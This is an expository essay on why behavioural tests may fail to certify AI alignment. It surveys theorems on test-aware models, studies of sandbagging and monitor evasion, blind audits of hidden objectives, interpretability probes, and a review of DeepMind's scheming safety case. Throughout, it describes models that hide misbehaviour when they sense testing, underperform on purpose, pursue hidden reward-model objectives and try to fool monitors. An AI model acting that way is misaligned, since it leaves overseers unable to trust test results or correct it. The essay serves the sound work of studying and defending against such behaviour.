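Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem from three assumptions:

1. The examiner observes behaviour in a finite set of conversations.
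2. A model's replies may depend on signs of testing.
3. There are two possible models that reply alike in all the tested conversations and differently in some others.

No test of this kind can therefore determine which of the two models the examiner has. The probability of any tested conversation depends on how likely the examiner is to write each message and how likely the model is to give each reply. These probabilities are the same for both models, so every possible record of the tests is equally probable for both. The total variation distance between the two distributions of records is zero, so further analysis of the records cannot identify the model.

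The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof does not need the second assumption, since the two models could differ outside the tests for any reason. But the second makes the third plausible, and it explains why more tests of the same recognisable kind may not help. Passing the tests shows only that a model is one of those that would behave the same way in them, and some of those models may not be trustworthy.

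Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated world of 100 squares, some of which contain lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe route in the tests, but they appear only half the time in use. One program avoids lava everywhere, while the other avoids it only where guardrails are plentiful and otherwise takes risky shortcuts. He ran each program 100,000 times in both settings.

| Program | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
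|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The first two figures correspond to nine and eight failures, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either program. An examiner who removed the guardrails from a few tests would soon have found the difference, but she would first have had to suspect that the guardrails mattered.

The example also suggests making tests look like ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro proves that the less a model can learn about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and use. Total variation distance gives a simple version of this result. Suppose an input is equally likely to come from a test or from use, and the best possible guesser can tell which only 55% of the time. The distance between the two kinds of input is then 0.1, because ½(1 + 0.1) = 0.55. A model that sees only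 the input can therefore be at most 10 percentage points more likely to misbehave in use than in tests. For that limit to fall to one percentage point, the best guesser must be right at most 50.5% of the time.

### Dangerous inputs that tests rarely include

Srivastava studies a model that misbehaves on certain inputs, which he calls triggers, and behaves exactly like a safe model on all others. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs the model receives in use. In one of his examples, testers include very little abusive language, but some users write that way most of the time.

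His result concerns *risk*, the average harm per input in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let L be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs. For any way of estimating risk from m random tests, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof has four steps:

1. The risks of the safe and unsafe models differ by at least δL.
2. Any estimate falls closer to one risk than to the other. If it falls closer to the wrong one, the error is at least half the difference, or δL/2.
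3. The two models can produce different results only if a test hits a trigger, and all m tests miss with probability (1 − ε)^m.
4. Even the best examiner therefore picks the wrong side with probability at least ½(1 − ε)^m, if either model was equally likely at the start. Multiplying this by δL/2 gives the bound.

Suppose that triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs and one in ten inputs in use, and that they always cause the greatest possible harm. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.1 and L = 1. After 10,000 tests the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023.

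| Tests | Chance of hitting a trigger | Minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.009 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.001 |

If the safe model's risk is 0, then the unsafe model's is 0.1, so an error of 0.023 is large. The smallest possible worst-case expected error for this pair is even larger, about 0.048. An examiner achieves it by reporting a risk of about 0.048 when 10,000 tests find no trigger. If the model is safe, her error is that amount. If it is unsafe, her error after those tests is slightly larger, but a tenth of the time a test exposes the model and she makes no error, so her average error is again about 0.048.

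The result depends on the examiner drawing test inputs at random and having no sample of inputs from actual use. If she knew which kind of input to include and made it 1% of her tests, 1,000 tests would almost certainly find the fault. Srivastava also assumes the worst possible pair of models, and says his bounds do not imply that typical models have triggers.

An examiner who chooses her own questions faces a much weaker limit, (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.000002 in this example. In that proof the triggers are scattered at random among all inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in tests. Triggers can be common in use and still go unnoticed by a clever examiner only if someone knows a secret that she does not, such as a password. Using standard but unproved assumptions from cryptography, Srivastava describes a case in which every input in use is a trigger and no efficient examiner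 without the secret can do noticeably better than guessing.

### Certifying what a system can distinguish

Mahran asks what limits an examiner who tries every possible input, and his answer depends on what she can tell apart. He describes the examiner and the system by their partitions, which group together the inputs each cannot tell apart. He assumes that a system's reply depends only on how the input appears to it, so the system must give the same reply to any two inputs it cannot tell apart.

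His central device is the *echo test*. The examiner sends an input, and the system passes if she cannot distinguish its reply from what she sent, even if the two texts differ.

In one of his examples, the inputs are 20 worked solutions to mathematical problems. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The examiner reads only the final answers, so the solutions fall into ten pairs, and she can't tell apart the two in each pair. She sends three systems a flawed solution whose answer is 8.

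| System | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the reasoning and the answer | Valid solution, answer 8 | Pass |
| Reads only the answer | Valid solution, answer 8 | Pass |
| Reads only the answer, and takes 8 for 3 | Valid solution, answer 3 | Fail |

The first two systems can give the same replies to all 20 inputs, although only the first can recognise flawed reasoning. The third has to give the same reply to an 8 and a 3, so its reply will be wrong for at least one of them.

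Mahran's two main theorems generalise these cases:

- **Emulation from above.** If a system draws every distinction the examiner draws, there is a way for it to pass every test she can grade, provided each input has an acceptable reply. It can also exactly imitate any system whose replies depend only on the distinctions she draws.
- **Detection from below.** If a system cannot distinguish two inputs that have no acceptable reply in common, it fails on at least one of them when the examiner tries both.

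A system that passes on every input therefore draws at least the examiner's distinctions, but it may draw others too. A failure is also ambiguous, because the first system could deliberately answer 3 whenever it was shown an 8. The examiner can conclude from a failure that a system lacks a distinction only if she knows the system is doing its best.

A second examiner who reads the reasoning would help if the first system cooperates, because it can then pass her test too, which proves that it reads the reasoning. But if it keeps sending valid solutions in reply to flawed ones, it will fail just as the second system does, and she will not know whether it is hiding an ability or lacks it. Someone who treated every failure on the original test as a sign of concealment would do even worse, because she would accuse the honest third system and clear the first, even if the first was hiding something.

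These theorems are about distinctions, not goals or skill. A program that copies its input passes every test that asks it to repeat something, even if it can't do mathematics. But one distinction, whether anyone will check what the model does, matters a great deal for safety. If an examiner finds that a model behaves badly only when it appears to be unobserved, then the model draws this distinction, but a model that behaves well in both conditions may still be able to draw it.

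### How much the proofs settle

One could object that this reasoning would also give us grounds to distrust sound bridges. A bridge that has carried lorries for fifty years might have a hidden exception, like Moore's machine that counts button presses, and collapse under its first purple lorry. Engineers ignore such possibilities, so it may seem that AI examiners should too.

Santos-Grueiro accepts that his theorem is conditional, and that a narrow enough set of hypotheses would avoid the problem. Physics narrows the hypotheses about the bridge, because it gives strong reasons to think that paint does not affect the load. Nothing similar is known about language models. Their replies depend on the wording of a prompt, and people train them to respond to context. Still, the objection is right about the theorem taken alone. The theorem shows that a doubt is consistent with the evidence, but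 taking that doubt seriously requires a further reason.

How much a pass shows depends on how likely a model is to hide its misbehaviour. Imagine 100 new models, of which 80 are trustworthy, 15 misbehave openly and 5 misbehave only when there is no sign of testing. If the tests catch all 15 that misbehave openly, 85 models pass, and 80 of those are trustworthy. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model is trustworthy from 80% to 94%. If only one of the 20 untrustworthy models hid its misbehaviour, a pass would raise the probability to 99%. The tests are valuable in either case, but repeating them will not raise the figure further, because all the remaining models will pass again.

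Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training to teach a small language model a rule for concealing misbehaviour. He offers this as a reply to people who expect such concealment to be rare because it requires a more complicated rule than behaving the same way everywhere. The result shows that the rule is easy to learn, but because he deliberately trained the model to follow it, the result does not show how often other training would produce the same behaviour by accident.

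His experiment also supports another objection, that exact imitation may be too difficult. The model responded perfectly to the two standard descriptions of its situation, one for testing and one for use. When he reworded these descriptions, it gave the intended response in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In two thirds of the cases, it gave neither of the responses he had taught it. An examiner who varied her wording would have noticed something odd.

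Mahran concedes that his first theorem proves only that a suitable way of replying exists. The system may be unable to work it out, or may not know what the examiner can see. He discusses an experiment by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel, who told models to do badly on purpose while a monitor program read their reasoning and answers. When the models did not know about the monitor, it approved 2–6% of their successful attempts. When they knew and tried to fool it, it approved 16–36%, so it still caught most attempts.

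An imperfect imitation shows only that a system differs from what it imitates. To identify concealment, an examiner has to know how an honest system with the same weakness would behave. Without that knowledge, the examiner can't rule out that a strange pattern of mistakes comes from a strange but honest model.

The proofs also leave out noise and memory. Noise can let a weak system pass by luck, but repeating the test makes this less likely. Mahran calculates that a system that cannot distinguish two inputs and replies at random has at most a ¼ chance of passing the echo test on both. If the examiner tries each input five times, the chance falls to at most (¼)⁵, or about one in a thousand. Noise in the imitation would help the examiner, because small differences add up over many observations. Memory mostly helps the system, because a model that remembered earlier conversations could behave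 well for a month and then change, and no test in the first month would reveal this.

### Whether current models recognise tests

Researchers have good evidence that some models can tell tests from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked several models which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing gives 0.5. By Mahran's reasoning, 0.83 is a minimum for how well the model can tell them apart, since it may not have used everything it could detect.

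A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. A stronger experiment changes what the model believes about its situation and measures the effect on its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, did this in 2025 with OpenAI's model o3, which they had trained not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. After the training, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to make the model less aware that it might be tested, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

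Anthropic reported something similar about its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same year. In about 13% of the transcripts from one automated safety test, the model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

By early 2026, signs that models could recognise tests had begun to affect what testers were willing to conclude. Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model frequently said that it was being tested. According to Anthropic's published account, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

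These findings establish that Santos-Grueiro's second assumption holds for some current models. They do not mean that the models behave badly in use, because a model might mention testing and then do what it would have done anyway.

### Blind audits

The best way to find out whether examiners would notice a hidden difference is to give them a model that is known to have one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to write whatever would score well with a *reward model*, a program that rates replies during training, even where the ratings were mistaken. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because its training had linked chocolate in recipes to high ratings from reward models.

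The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and search its training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read replies, as most customers do, did not find it.

This result is suggestive, but the trial was small. With four teams, there was a one in four chance that a single failure unrelated to access would fall on the team with the least access. The successful teams could both look inside the model and read its training data, so the result does not show how much each helped. All the teams also knew there was something to find, which an examiner of an ordinary model does not.

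Anthropic researchers later gave the same model to an automated auditor, a language model with auditing tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another program combined the findings of many attempts.

A team at the UK's AI Security Institute organised a harder contest, which Jordan Taylor and colleagues described in December 2025. One group prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and another group could not reliably identify the underperforming ones. Behavioural tests failed because these models imitated a weaker model well, which is the situation in Mahran's first theorem. Further training on a single correct example brought out their full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

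AuditBench, released in 2026, is a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds. In tests on these models, an automated auditor did best with tools that generated many varied prompts, although tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped. A skilled examiner who sees only a model's replies may therefore do better than one who has the weights but uses them poorly. The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the hidden behaviour was produced, so a method's success rate on models with planted faults may not hold for faults that arise in other ways.

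### Looking inside

White-box tests can distinguish two models that give identical replies. If one model avoids lava everywhere and another first checks for guardrails, their internal activity may differ even in tests where both take the safe route. Santos-Grueiro therefore suggests that examiners record a model's internal activity as well as its replies.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms and how they produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues wrote the survey because ordinary safety training and testing do not reliably deal with failures such as deception, but they say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to deal with them either.

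Many of these methods use a *probe*, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for a particular feature. A probe might be meant to detect, for example, whether a model is treating its situation as a test. Mahran compares such a probe to the examiner who read only final answers. Different readings for two inputs show that the model's internal states differ, but equal readings don't show that the states match unless the probe preserves all the information about them.

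Srivastava gives a formula for correcting a probe's mistakes. Let q be the share of inputs in use that the probe flags, a the share of triggers that it correctly flags, and b the share of other inputs that it wrongly flags. The true share of triggers, p, is then

p = (q − b) / (a − b).

For example, if a probe flags 90% of triggers, 10% of other inputs, and 18% of inputs overall, then the estimated share of inputs that are triggers is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 10%.

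This avoids waiting for rare triggers to appear in tests, but it requires a sample of inputs from actual use and a good estimate of a. The examiner can measure a only on triggers she already knows about. Suppose she measured it on planted triggers, but the model also has a natural fault that the probe does not respond to. The probe then flags 10% of the inputs that trigger this fault, the same share as for harmless inputs, so q stays at 10% however common the fault is. The formula gives p = 0, and the examiner wrongly concludes that there are no triggers.

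An examiner with access to the weights can also alter them. In 2025, Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of language models. Noise usually lowers a model's test scores, but when the researchers had told the models to underperform, the noise raised the scores in all 17 combinations of model and test that Mahran reports. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it disrupted the ability. A model that was actually weak would have no hidden ability to recover. Mahran's theorem about perfect imitation does not rule out this method, because the theorem concerns a model that the examiner leaves unchanged. The method may work less well on difficult tasks, where the noise could destroy the ability as quickly as it disrupts the underperformance.

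A simpler source of evidence is a record that the model cannot edit. Suppose a coding model writes in its report that it ran all the safety checks, and writes the same in its reasoning. Both come from the model, so their agreement adds little. If the computer's own log shows no checks, the report is false. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of evidence can use it to hide only what all the other sources miss, provided that the examiner compares the sources and the model does not affect the others.

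### DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. An argument of this kind, supported by evidence, is called a *safety case*. It had two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation.
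2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

This avoids having to prove that the model has good goals. But the second step infers an inability from poor test results, and Mahran says this inference requires the model's cooperation. A model with both abilities might recognise the tests and fail them on purpose. The reply that a model would need these same abilities to fail so skilfully assumes that it lacks them, which is what the tests were supposed to show. Other evidence could support that assumption, such as further training that failed to improve the scores.

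Six outside reviewers each spent roughly one day a week for about three months examining DeepMind's argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises DeepMind for stating its reasoning clearly and releasing its tests, but identifies several problems that better test results would not solve.

DeepMind's paper left the scope of its claim unclear. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses of over a billion dollars from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the tools and long-term memory that people might connect to it. Equal test results for the language model alone would be little evidence about a version with more tools. The paper applied its argument to use within the company but did not specify whether that meant a few research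 teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also questioned the first step, in which DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model would need comparable skill. They found no detailed evidence for this, and pointed to two incidents that involved no stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and an error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 led to 45 minutes of mistaken orders that cost more than $460 million.

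Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that a saboteur could have done the same and escaped notice. But a saboteur who needed only one change to get through would not have to escape notice afterwards. If one change can be enough, a model could be much less stealthy than the best human and still be dangerous. A test of top-level stealth could then accurately report that the model failed, but that result would not support the conclusion that the model is safe.

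The reviewers' last concern about scope was how long the argument would remain valid. It depends on models lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of them because a model that is aware of its situation is more useful. The reviewers therefore recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.
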